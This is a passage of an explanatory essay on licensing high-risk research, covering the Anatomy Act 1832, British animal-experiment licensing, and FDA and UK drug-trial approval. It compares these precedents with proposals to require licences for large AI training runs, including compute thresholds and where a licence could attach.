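# Licensing high-risk research before it starts: the precedents, and whether they could govern large AI training runs

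## What a research licence is and what an AI training run involves

A research licence is a legal permission that a scientist, university or company must obtain before starting a particular kind of work. Anyone who starts without one commits an offence, even if no harm results. Most research needs no licence. Governments require one for a fairly short list of activities, including dissecting human bodies, experimenting on live animals, running nuclear reactors and growing human embryos in the laboratory. Since 2023, some researchers, company executives and legislators have proposed adding to that list the training of very large artificial intelligence (AI) models, which is the computation that produces systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

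The proposals rest partly on a contrast between embryo research and AI training. Britain's embryo law bars anyone from creating a human embryo "except in pursuance of a licence" (*Activities governed by the Act*). At the start of December 2026, developers in most countries could still train an AI model of any size without permission. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on advanced models authorises no mandatory licence for developing them. Federal safety rules for such models were still proposals in mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of the largest models but does not make them wait for approval before training. China's 2023 rules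 on generative AI cover services for the public but exclude research that has not reached the public.

### A licence and its near relations

Suppose scientists at Marlow, an invented laboratory, want to alter a bird flu virus to learn which mutations would let it spread among mammals. The results might help vaccine makers, but the altered virus might also escape. A government can deal with Marlow in several ways, and people often loosely call most of them "licences".

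Under a licence in the strict sense, Marlow needs approval before it starts work. A standing regulator (a permanent public body with legal power to grant, inspect, vary, suspend and revoke licences) reviews the plans, may visit the building, and then approves the work, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. If the scientists begin before the regulator decides, they break the law, even if the virus never leaves its flask and the regulator was about to approve the work. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) uses the same idea. According to the legal review site Jotwell's summary, it defines a permit as allowing particular conduct that the law would otherwise prohibit.

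Registration, or notification, requires much less. Marlow sends in a form that states what it will do, where, and who is in charge, then starts work. Officials learn where the risky laboratories are, but nobody has judged the experiment. A rule's name is a poor guide to which kind of rule it is. Biber and Ruhl note that the main US statute on how agencies operate counts registration as a form of "license". The US programme that "registers" laboratories holding certain dangerous germs also imposes security checks and inspections, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites it as a case of approval before development. A better test is whether Marlow has to wait for an answer that might be no. Some rules require notice and then a fixed pause during which the authority may object, which for Marlow amounts to a licence with a deadline for the regulator.

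Ethics review is separate from licensing. A committee, often at the researchers' own institution, mainly considers the people whose bodies, samples or data a study uses. It would ask, for example, whether the volunteers whose blood Marlow tests against the virus understood what they agreed to. Funders, journals and sometimes statutes require the committee's approval, so a refusal can stop a project. But the committee seldom inspects laboratories, and it doesn't usually consider the neighbours who would catch an escaped virus. Some projects need both ethics approval and a licence. In Britain, embryo researchers need an independent ethics committee's approval before they apply for a licence, according to *Applying for a research licence*, guidance from the regulator, the HFEA.

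Product approval applies to things for sale. If Marlow turns its findings into a vaccine, it must persuade a drug regulator that the vaccine is safe and works before selling it. That requirement does not cover what Marlow kept in its freezer five years earlier. But regulators of dangerous products often regulate development too. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before a test flight. They need one because a prototype, like an airliner, can crash and hurt people on the ground.

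Liability leaves Marlow free to begin, and people can sue if the virus escapes and makes them ill. The prospect of a lawsuit may make Marlow careful beforehand, but it is a weaker deterrent when the damage would far exceed what Marlow owns, or when nobody could trace the outbreak back to Marlow. Fines for breaking compulsory safety standards can apply before anyone is hurt, but an inspector has to find the breach, and by then the work is under way. A power to halt work in an emergency also takes effect only after the work has begun. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill before the US Congress that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under that bill the government has to notice the danger and justify stopping the work, whereas under a licence the applicant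 has to justify starting it. If officials know too little to decide on a licence, the work waits.

Marlow might also agree by contract to obey a private supervisory body. This is voluntary licensing, and it depends on Marlow's continued consent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes such contracts for AI laboratories, acknowledges that a laboratory facing an order to halt years of work can withdraw, restructure or move to a country that the contract does not reach. It suggests that funders, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business, but still treats the contract as a stopgap until legislatures pass a licensing statute.

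A licence is the most intrusive of these tools, and it imposes a burden every time, including in the many cases where the work is harmless. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), written for service businesses rather than research, provides a useful test of when that burden is justified. A member state may require prior authorisation only if the scheme does not discriminate, an overriding public interest justifies it, and no milder measure would do, in particular because later inspection "would take place too late to be genuinely effective". A licence requirement for Marlow's virus would easily pass this test, because nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread, while one for a laboratory that breeds tomatoes would normally fail.

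Regulators can also reduce the burden of licensing by approving a whole category of activity at once. Biber and Ruhl call this a general permit, and contrast it with a specific permit, for which an agency studies one applicant's plans in detail. Marlow might need a specific permit for the bird flu experiment and rely on a general one for routine work with weakened strains.

### Five questions to ask of any licence

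Licensing regimes differ mainly in how they answer five questions.

1. What does the law forbid without a licence? For Marlow, this means a list of viruses or a description of risky alterations. A narrow list invites scientists to work just outside it, and a broad one catches student laboratories. Some laws also forbid certain acts outright, so that no licence can authorise them.
2. Who decides? It might be a minister, a permanent agency, a panel of scientists or a local board, and the members may or may not come from the field they regulate.
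3. What must the applicant show? Competent staff and a secure building are the usual minimum. Some regimes ask whether a safer method would answer the same question. Others apply a harm-benefit test, under which the regulator grants permission only if the expected benefit justifies the expected harm.
4. How does the regulator check compliance? Inspectors may visit before the work, during it, or both. Many regimes name one person who answers for the laboratory.
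5. What happens on breach? Working without a licence and breaking a licence's conditions are usually separate matters, and the penalties run from a warning to prison. Under Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, an act that no licence could have permitted carries up to ten years.

### How a developer makes a large AI model

To apply the first of these questions to AI, we need to know roughly what developers do. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program uses to turn one piece of text into another. Training sets these numbers. After many small trial runs to settle the design, the developer starts the main training run. Thousands of specialised chips work through an enormous body of text, and at each step the model predicts the next word or part of a word. The program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts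 every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. The main run takes weeks or months.

The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and has it attempt tasks such as mathematics problems or pieces of code, strengthening whatever led to a high score (reinforcement learning). Staff and outside evaluators test the model, including for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Testing and further training usually alternate. The developer's staff often use the model in their work before any customer does, and sometimes no customer ever does. To release the model, the developer can either keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which it can later withdraw, or publish the weights, after which anyone can keep a copy.

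A licence could attach at nearly any point in this sequence, and the choice determines how much evidence the regulator has in hand.

| Where the licence attaches | What needs permission | What the regulator can examine |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Operating as an AI developer at all | Management, security, past conduct |
| The chips | Supplying large amounts of computing power | Who the customer is, and how much it wants |
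| The main training run | Starting the computation | Plans, precautions, results from smaller models |
| Further training | Adding abilities to an existing model | The model as it stands, with early test results |
| Internal use | Letting staff put the model to work | Fuller tests of a nearly finished model |
| Release | Selling access or publishing the weights | The finished model and the record of its internal use |

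Release is the familiar place for a gate because it resembles drug approval. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a 2025 Senate bill put its gate there. Anderljung and colleagues, writing in 2023, thought a gate at release might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before release, or an employee can leak it. Developers try models out on paid testers and use them internally, which blurs the line between "development" and "deployment". A company may also never release a model and instead use it to make other things to sell. In Marlow's terms, the danger begins when the altered virus exists, before there is a vaccine to approve.

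When a regulator licenses a training run before it starts, there is no model to test yet. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, which makes it hard for a developer to promise that a planned model will lack them. The conditions they suggest for a development licence therefore concern the developer more than the model: security against theft, registers of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. Checking these is more like checking Marlow's airlocks than judging its vaccine. They also thought licensing was too heavy a requirement for the models of 2023.

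A check before training starts could be introduced in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path on which companies would at first only notify the government of a planned large run. Later they might have to submit a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear plants do. Eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance. The scheme becomes a licence only at that last stage, when the company must wait for a decision and the regulator can refuse.

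The approach in the first row of the table also has advocates. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, that would require AI companies to hold a public charter, much as national banks do (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

### Counting compute

Any rule about "large" training runs needs a measure of size. The usual one is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it before the run starts, which it cannot do reliably for the model's abilities. The sum has four factors:

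compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and hardware failures interrupt the work. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so a 30-day run performs roughly 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, passing 10^25 on the third day. With a tenth as many chips, reaching 10^26 would take more than nine months.

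A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, while US state laws such as California's, and the main bills in Congress, use 10^26. Training above either threshold brings duties such as reporting and risk assessment, but does not require permission. A fixed threshold may become less meaningful as training methods improve.

The wording of a threshold matters as much as the number. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A main run of 8 × 10^25 operations would fall below its threshold, but reinforcement learning that added another 3 × 10^25 would carry the model over it, perhaps months after the main run ended. A licensing law with that definition would have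 to require developers to state their planned total at the outset, or require a second decision partway through.

One American licence already affects training, though it applies to suppliers of computing power. Under an export rule of November 2026, they need a licence to give Chinese and certain other foreign companies remote access to large amounts of advanced computing, including for training models, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule measures the capacity offered, not the total computation used. Its limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At roughly the chip speed assumed in the calculation above and 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more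 than ten years to reach 10^26.

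## Anatomy schools and animal laboratories, 1832 to 1986

Britain began to license research because its medical schools had run short of corpses. Surgeons learned anatomy by dissection, and student numbers were rising. Before 1832, however, only the bodies of executed criminals were legally available, according to the Science Museum Group's *An Act for regulating Schools of Anatomy*. Anatomists bought the rest from gangs who robbed fresh graves. A good body could sell for £10, several months' wages for a labourer.

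Instead of robbing graves, William Burke and William Hare killed about sixteen people in Edinburgh in 1828, most of them poor, and sold the bodies to the anatomist Robert Knox. Hare testified against Burke and went free, Burke was hanged, and Knox never stood trial. A bill to regulate anatomy failed in the House of Lords in 1829. Then, in November 1831, a London gang tried to sell a murdered boy to King's College, where staff grew suspicious and called the police. King's College London's *The Anatomy Act of 1832* recounts that Herbert Mayo, an anatomist at the college, wrote a letter urging that the murder of the "Italian Boy" be used as the pretext for bringing the legislation back. A new bill became law nine months after the arrests.

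The preamble to the *Anatomy Act, 1832* gives the prevention of murder as one of its purposes. The Act aimed to make murder unprofitable by giving anatomists a cheap legal supply of bodies. The home secretary could license any qualified doctor, anatomy teacher or medical student whose application carried the signatures of two magistrates. The magistrates certified only that the applicant was about to practise anatomy, and nobody asked how skilled he was or what he hoped to learn. Someone had to notify the home secretary of the place of dissection at least a week before the first body arrived. Inspectors could then visit at any time.

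The new supply came from the poor. Whoever had lawful possession of a body could hand it over for dissection unless the dead person had objected or a relative did. When someone died in a workhouse or prison, the institution usually had possession. The Highland Archive Centre observes that this moved the "punishment" of dissection from convicted murderers to people whose only crime was poverty. The trade in stolen bodies soon collapsed, as the Act intended. The licence protected anatomists from prosecution and the public from murderers, but the people whose bodies the schools used had little say. Consent became the basis of the law only much later, and the Human Tissue Act 2004 now governs dissection.

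### Vivisection and the Act of 1876

Experiments on living animals, which Victorians called vivisection, became a public controversy in the 1870s as physiology grew into a profession. At a British Medical Association meeting in Norwich in August 1874, the French doctor Eugène Magnan injected dogs with alcohol and absinthe to show their effects. Some of the audience protested, and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) prosecuted under the existing cruelty law, which applied only after the event. By then Magnan had returned to France, where the law could not reach him, and the magistrates dismissed the case against the local doctors.

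Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer and campaigner for women's rights, organised a petition to the RSPCA and then founded her own society. Rival bills reached Parliament in 1875, one from her side and a milder one supported by Charles Darwin and other scientists. The government referred the matter to a Royal Commission, whose members included the biologist Thomas Huxley and a critic of vivisection. The commission recommended regulation early in 1876. Doctors then lobbied the home secretary hard and won changes that weakened the government's bill, especially its protection of cats and dogs.

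Under the Cruelty to Animals Act, 1876, anyone who wanted to perform a painful experiment on a living vertebrate needed a personal licence from the home secretary, who could limit its duration, add conditions and revoke it. The experiment had to aim at new knowledge that was useful to physiology or medicine. The animal had to be under anaesthetic throughout, and the experimenter had to kill it before it woke if it would otherwise be in pain.

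A scientist who wanted to depart from these rules needed a certificate as well as a licence. Different certificates covered working without anaesthetic, letting the animal recover, demonstrating to students, and using cats, dogs or horses. The president of a learned body such as the Royal Society and a professor in a medical subject had to sign each one, and the home secretary could disallow it. He could also restrict research to registered addresses, and had to approve every place where teachers used live animals. Inspectors visited the registered places. No licence could authorise a painful experiment in front of the general public, which carried a fine of up to £50 for a first offence.

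Scientists organised to influence both the text of the Act and how it was applied. Physiologists founded the Physiological Society in 1876, while the bill was taking shape. In 1882 doctors who resented refusals and delays formed the Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research. For about thirty years the Home Office sent it licence applications for advice, so the applicants' own profession helped decide who could experiment. Cobbe concluded that the Act protected experimenters better than animals, and began demanding the abolition of animal experiments.

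The 1876 licence was issued to an individual. Once a physiologist had the licence and the right certificates, officials did not ask whether a particular line of work was worth the suffering it caused. This mattered more as the number of experiments grew from a few hundred a year in the late 1870s to more than five million a year in the early 1970s.

### Three licences

The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 kept the personal licence and added separate licences for the research project and the institution. It applies to "regulated procedures", which are those that may cause an animal pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm at least equal to that of a skilfully given injection (Home Office, *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025*, 2026). The Act protects living vertebrates other than humans, and cephalopods such as octopuses. It does not cover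 crabs and lobsters, though ministers have agreed a phased plan that may extend it to them.

The regulator is the Animals in Science Regulation Unit, a part of the Home Office that had about 34 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of 2024. Its annual report for that year, the latest, gives these figures:

| Licence | Who holds it | What it allows | In force at end of 2024 | Granted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
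| Establishment | A university, company or breeder | Keeping and using animals in named places | 134 | 2 |
| Project | The scientist in charge | A programme of work with specified procedures | 2,315 | 472 |
| Personal | Each person who handles the experiment | Particular procedures on particular kinds of animal | 13,311 | 2,164 |

An experiment is lawful only if the person, the project and the place are all authorised. A trained technician in an approved building still commits an offence by carrying out a procedure that no project licence covers.

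Suppose a neuroscientist at a British university wants to test a compound against epilepsy in mice. The university already has an establishment licence, which lists the rooms and the named persons, including a veterinary surgeon and one individual who answers for compliance across the institution. The scientist's team take training courches, apply for personal licences, and work under supervision until they have shown they are competent.

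The scientist then drafts the project application, which must show that no satisfactory method avoids animals (replacement), that the plan uses as few as the science allows (reduction), and that the methods cause as little suffering as possible (refinement). The law requires these "3Rs" before anyone weighs benefits. The application divides the work into protocols and proposes a severity limit for each. The usual categories are mild, moderate, severe, and "non-recovery", which means the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. Because the limit caps what any one mouse may go through, the scientist must also state which signs, such as a given loss of weight, will make the team stop and usually kill the animal.

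The university's Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body examines the draft application, and the establishment licence holder signs it, before it goes to the government. A Home Office inspector then applies the harm-benefit test, counting the suffering of the mice as the harm. Applications to use cats, dogs, horses or primates must also show that no other species would be suitable, and the most contentious projects go to an independent advisory body, the Animals in Science Committee. The inspector has 40 working days for an ordinary application. If the inspector returns it with questions, the revised version gets another 40. Project licences last up to five years.

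A standard condition requires the scientist to tell the regulator as soon as possible if a severity limit or another control has been, or probably has been, breached during the experiments. The regulator received 2,466 such reports in 2024. It also audits the institution. In a typical audit, one to three inspectors spend a day looking mainly at the rooms and at how the university governs its animal work, and they may never examine the epilepsy project. In 2024 the regulator audited 68 of the 134 establishments. Ten of the visits were unannounced, and five audits were remote.

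### What the regulator finds, and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Researchers in Great Britain carried out 2.54 million procedures in 2025, the fewest since the 1986 Act took effect, according to the Home Office. Nearly half involved breeding genetically altered animals. Of the other 1.32 million, which were experiments, 1% (about 13,000) were severe. But procedures on some specially protected animals increased, with those on primates up 15% to 2,236 and those on dogs up 9% to 2,889.

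The regulator confirmed 146 breaches at 45 establishments in 2024. *Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches*, by the campaign group Cruelty Free International, gives the correct number of animals involved, but the regulator counted 189 that experienced more than brief, mild suffering because of a breach. Most of the 22,000 were in a single case, in which faulty controls let temperature and humidity drift in a building that held 15,577 mice and rats. Five of those animals suffered as a result. The penalties were light, and in 110 cases the only consequence was advice from an inspector. The regulator also issued 36 letters of reprimand and two compliance notices, which put the licence at risk if the holder does not fix the problem. More serious cases can lead to suspension or revocation of the licence, or to prosecution and a possible prison sentence.

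The Home Office has since reorganised the regulator, which began working under a new operating model in late 2025. The minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the inspectorate grew from an average of 14.5 full-time posts in 2023 to 22 in 2026 (*Animal Experiments*, 2026, on the website Parallel Parliament). The extra staff were needed because, at the end of 2024, the licensing team had 8.2 inspectors to handle 472 new project licences and 905 amendments a year, or about 168 decisions each, not counting personal licences. The Animals in Science Committee's *Minutes of the 50th Meeting* (2026) record that a new governance board was about to start work and that officials were reviewing how long licences should last. Trials of a revised audit programme were on hold while staff changed over.

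The application form may change too. The NC3Rs, the national centre that promotes the 3Rs, reviewed it for the Home Office and recommended 12 changes in September 2026. The recommendations would shorten a typical application by about a quarter and make it easier for scientists to adopt gentler methods partway through a project, according to *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment processes to maximise 3Rs impacts*.

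### Why the Home Office almost never refuses

The Home Office refused one application for a project licence in the four years from January 2021, as the minister Dan Jarvis confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2025). It granted 932 in 2023 and 2024. The refused project, for training and education, failed on replacement because a satisfactory alternative existed. No application in those four years formally failed the harm-benefit test, which is supposed to be central to the system. Earlier records are similar, with no formal refusals of any kind from 2004 to 2006.

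Critics take this as a sign that the regulator is too close to the people it regulates. Ministers have given almost the same answer for 35 years. In Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, the minister Angela Rumbold said that inspectors discussed most project applications with scientists at an early stage. Scientists then redrafted or withdrew the weak ones, so a formal refusal was seldom necessary. Jarvis said in 2025 that the system "means that the number of refusals tends towards zero".

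A refusal rate near zero could mean that a strict regulator has well-advised applicants or that the regulator approves everything. The number of applications dropped or changed before a decision is more useful. The best evidence for the government's side is old. Hansard (2002) reports that officials refused one project application over two years, while 115 did not proceed. Some of those 115 may have lost their funding or their lead scientist, but if inspectors dissuaded even a quarter of the applicants, they screened out far more projects than the refusal count suggests.

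The recent evidence is thinner. Jarvis reported in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2024) that the average successful application went through 2.4 versions that year, and that the regulator does not count withdrawals but considers them rare. If both refusals and withdrawals are rare, nearly every application that reaches an inspector ends in a licence, and the defence rests on how much the rewriting changes. The average does not distinguish a second version that halves the number of mice or lowers a severity limit from one that only adds a missing reference.

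Inspectors also find it hard to weigh harm against benefit for some projects. Contract laboratories can hold generic "service" licences for a category of tests, such as toxicity testing for outside clients, without the regulator knowing the details of each test. These licences resemble the general permits described earlier. The campaign group Animal Aid calls this "blind approval", and Plant Based News' *MPs Call For End To 'Blind Approval' Animal Testing* reported that six such licences, granted in the first three months of 2026, covered more than 100,000 animals. An inspector can judge the harm of a category of test fairly well because the procedures are standard, but the benefit depends on which substance the client sends, which the inspector does not know.

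The charge that the regulator depends on those it regulates has support beyond the refusal figures. Licence holders' annual fees fund the regulator, and the Home Office planned to raise them by 16% in April 2026, partly because the number of personal and establishment licences was falling. The regulator also relies largely on licence holders for information. Establishments reported 101 of the 146 breaches of 2024, another 36 came to light through the reports that scientists must file when an experiment exceeds its limits, and audits uncovered four. In the petition *Launch a public inquiry into the regulation of animal experimentation*, Peter Egan objects to this reliance and states that no breach of the Act has led to a fine or prosecution in ten years.

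The regulator regards self-reporting as a sign that an institution takes the rules seriously, and this view has some merit. A couple of dozen inspectors cannot watch more than 13,000 licence holders, and institutions would stop reporting breaches if every admission led to prosecution. But self-reporting reveals most about institutions that are already honest. Audits found few breaches, perhaps because few remain hidden, or perhaps because one-day visits, most of them announced, are a poor way to find them.

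Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because section 24 of the 1986 Act forbids officials to disclose what applicants tell them in confidence. Cruelty Free International tested that rule after learning that the Home Office had resumed licensing tests of cosmetics ingredients in 2019. According to Gibson (2026), in *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around UK animal experiments is unlawful*, the department had refused such licences for 30 years because it held that cosmetics did not justify the suffering. The group wanted to see how the harm-benefit assessment had changed.

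On 21 August 2026 the Upper Tribunal, which hears information appeals, ruled that the refusal had violated the group's right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. The group still did not get the documents, because the judges could not interpret section 24 in a way that fitted the Convention and had no power to declare the two incompatible, according to the official summary of *Cruelty Free International v 1) Information Commissioner 2) Home Office* (2026). Gibson expects the case to go to the Court of Appeal. For now, nobody outside the system can compare a scientist's first draft with the licence the Home Office eventually granted, though that comparison would show better than any count of refusals whether inspectors change what happens to the animals.

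## Drug trials and nuclear reactors, 1937 to the present

People who want governments to license AI development usually cite the regulators of medicines and nuclear power, and seldom the rules on animal experiments. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses both drug and nuclear regulation as models for an AI approval scheme. For animal experiments, the Home Office makes one main decision about a project, then relies on reports and occasional audits. Drug and nuclear regulators make several decisions as a project puts more people at risk, and they ask for new evidence as it advances.

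### From sulfanilamide to thalidomide

In the 1930s an American company could legally sell a new medicine that nobody had tested. In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and a powder. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and its laboratory checked only the flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

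*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how almost the entire field force of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 239 inspectors and chemists, searched for the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the product only because the company had labelled it an "elixir" rather than a "solution", and "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol.

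A bill to strengthen the drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's history of itself. The deaths prompted Congress to pass it, and President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. A manufacturer now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but sales could begin if the FDA did not object within 60 days. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, companies could also send doctors drugs that the FDA had not yet cleared and ask the doctors to "try them out" on patients.

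In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and Canada were prescribing for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to its newest reviewer, Frances Kelsey, because her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill (WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026)). Kelsey found the safety evidence thin and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period. She also resisted pressure from the company. In 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

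Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but it still reached American patients. Merrell had supplied it to about 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and roughly 20,000 people took it. This was in effect an unregulated trial, because the law controlled sales and Merrell was not yet selling the drug. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links thalidomide to birth defects in 17 American children.

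Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and advertising, without much support in Congress. After thalidomide, Congress unanimously passed a strengthened version of his bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using well-controlled trials. They also needed the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas previously they could start selling if the agency did not object. Researchers had to get informed consent from their subjects, with some exceptions. The FDA also gained closer oversight of trials, and in 1963 it used its new powers to require companies to submit an application before first giving a new drug to people.

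### Britain's voluntary committee

Thalidomide was sold in Britain from 1958 to 1961, when no British law required anyone to review a new drug. In April 1963 the government announced an expert Committee on Safety of Drugs, which would advise whether a drug's toxicity tests were adequate before clinical trials began, and whether the trials were adequate before the drug went into general use. Hansard (1963) records that two members of the group that proposed the committee, Sir Hugh Linstead and a Mr Grosset, dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough. Ministers replied that legislation would take time and drug safety should not wait for it.

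The committee had no legal power. Drug companies agreed to abide by its decisions, knowing that the government would legislate if they did not. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), written to oppose the statutory system about to replace the committee, reported that it took under three months on average to decide whether a company could market a drug. Its staff telephoned a company's medical director when something looked wrong instead of waiting to send a formal letter, and it cost a fraction of the FDA's budget. The article also claimed that the committee had not made one important mistake in its seven years. The article was partisan, but the scheme does seem to have worked. It had favourable conditions, including a threat of legislation that companies believed and one dominant customer, the National Health Service.

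The *Medicines Act 1968*, which took effect in 1971, gave the committee's two decisions legal force by requiring a certificate before a clinical trial and a licence before sale. Section 31 barred companies from supplying a drug for a trial without one of these permissions, but exempted doctors who tested a drug on their own patients on their own initiative. Officials did not begin checking drugs already on sale when the Act took effect until 1975, and finished in 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, a study of a hormone pregnancy test that stayed on the market without further review.

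From 1981, Britain let a company skip the trial certificate if it sent officials a summary of its data and they did not object within 35 days. New trial regulations replaced the 1968 system in 2004.

### How a company gets permission to test a drug on people

Suppose the epilepsy compound from the previous section works in mice, and an American company wants to try it in people. The company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The IND contains the animal results, the manufacturing process, the plan for the first trial and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. An ethics committee must separately approve the trial.

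The company then waits 30 days. Under the regulation (FDA, 2001), the application takes effect at the end of that period unless the agency objects, and nobody may give the drug to a human subject before then. In the terms used earlier, the IND is a licence with a deadline for the regulator. If the agency does not respond in time, the trial may begin, whereas since 1962 a company has needed the agency's explicit approval to sell a drug.

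The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend a trial. For an early trial, FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists grounds such as an unreasonable risk of injury, unqualified investigators, misleading information for the doctors, or too little data to judge the danger. A plan that could not answer the trial's research question is a ground for a hold only in later phases. So the FDA does not make the kind of harm-benefit judgement about the first human test that British inspectors make about experiments on mice.

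If the FDA places a hold on a trial in progress, the company cannot recruit anyone new, and patients usually have to stop taking the drug unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. The agency must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has another 30 days to decide, and the trial cannot resume until the agency allows it.

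Trials normally go through three phases. The table shows typical numbers of participants, taken from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (2012), and success rates, taken from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), a report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the US biotechnology trade group.

| Stage | People who take the drug | What the company needs to learn | Drugs that move on |
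|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80, often healthy volunteers | What dose people tolerate and what the body does with it | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work, and its common side effects | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 58% |
| FDA review | No new trial required | Whether the whole record justifies sale | 91% |

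Companies use phase 1 results to choose doses for phase 2, and phase 2 results to decide whether exposing thousands of people in phase 3 is justified. The law does not require a separate licence for each phase, however. Once the IND is in effect, a company can add a new trial by sending the plan to the FDA and getting an ethics committee's approval, without another 30-day wait. The FDA keeps control because it can impose a hold at any time, and because companies must report unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions within seven days. Companies usually meet FDA officials before phase 3, since the agency could refuse to approve the drug if the trial is badly designed.

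Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9%, so about one in thirteen drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) used a different method and got 13.8%. BIO found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from phase 1 to approval. The failure rate is highest in phase 2, when companies learn whether a drug that patients can tolerate also works. By then a few hundred people have usually taken it, compared with the thousands who would take it in phase 3.

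Estimates of the cost vary more. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) put it at $2.6 billion for each approved drug, using confidential data from large companies. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public filings, many from smaller firms, and found a median of $985 million. Both figures include the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Neither measures the cost of regulation, because companies would run some of these trials anyway to persuade doctors and insurers.

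The strongest complaint against the system is that patients die while useful drugs wait for approval. Unlike the victims of a drug that the FDA should have stopped, these patients can't be identified, so officials have reason to be too cautious. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries.

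The argument is now about first-in-human trials, which the US government says can take up to two years in the United States and go much faster in China and Australia (FDA, 2026). In Australia a company can usually start a trial once an ethics committee approves it and the company notifies the national regulator. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), China overtook the United States in its share of phase 1 trials in 2021.

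In September 2026 the FDA opened a pilot scheme in which companies prepare their applications with research institutions and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. The agency hopes to find problems before the 30-day period begins. It also clarified how little manufacturing data a first trial needs, which it says could save companies 6 to 12 months.

These changes may not address the main cause of delay. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, said in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out* that most delays in early trials arise at the hospitals and clinics that run them. A 30-day wait cannot account for much of a two-year delay. Preparing for the FDA's questions could account for more, and the pilot is meant to shorten that preparation.

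### The agency that promoted and policed

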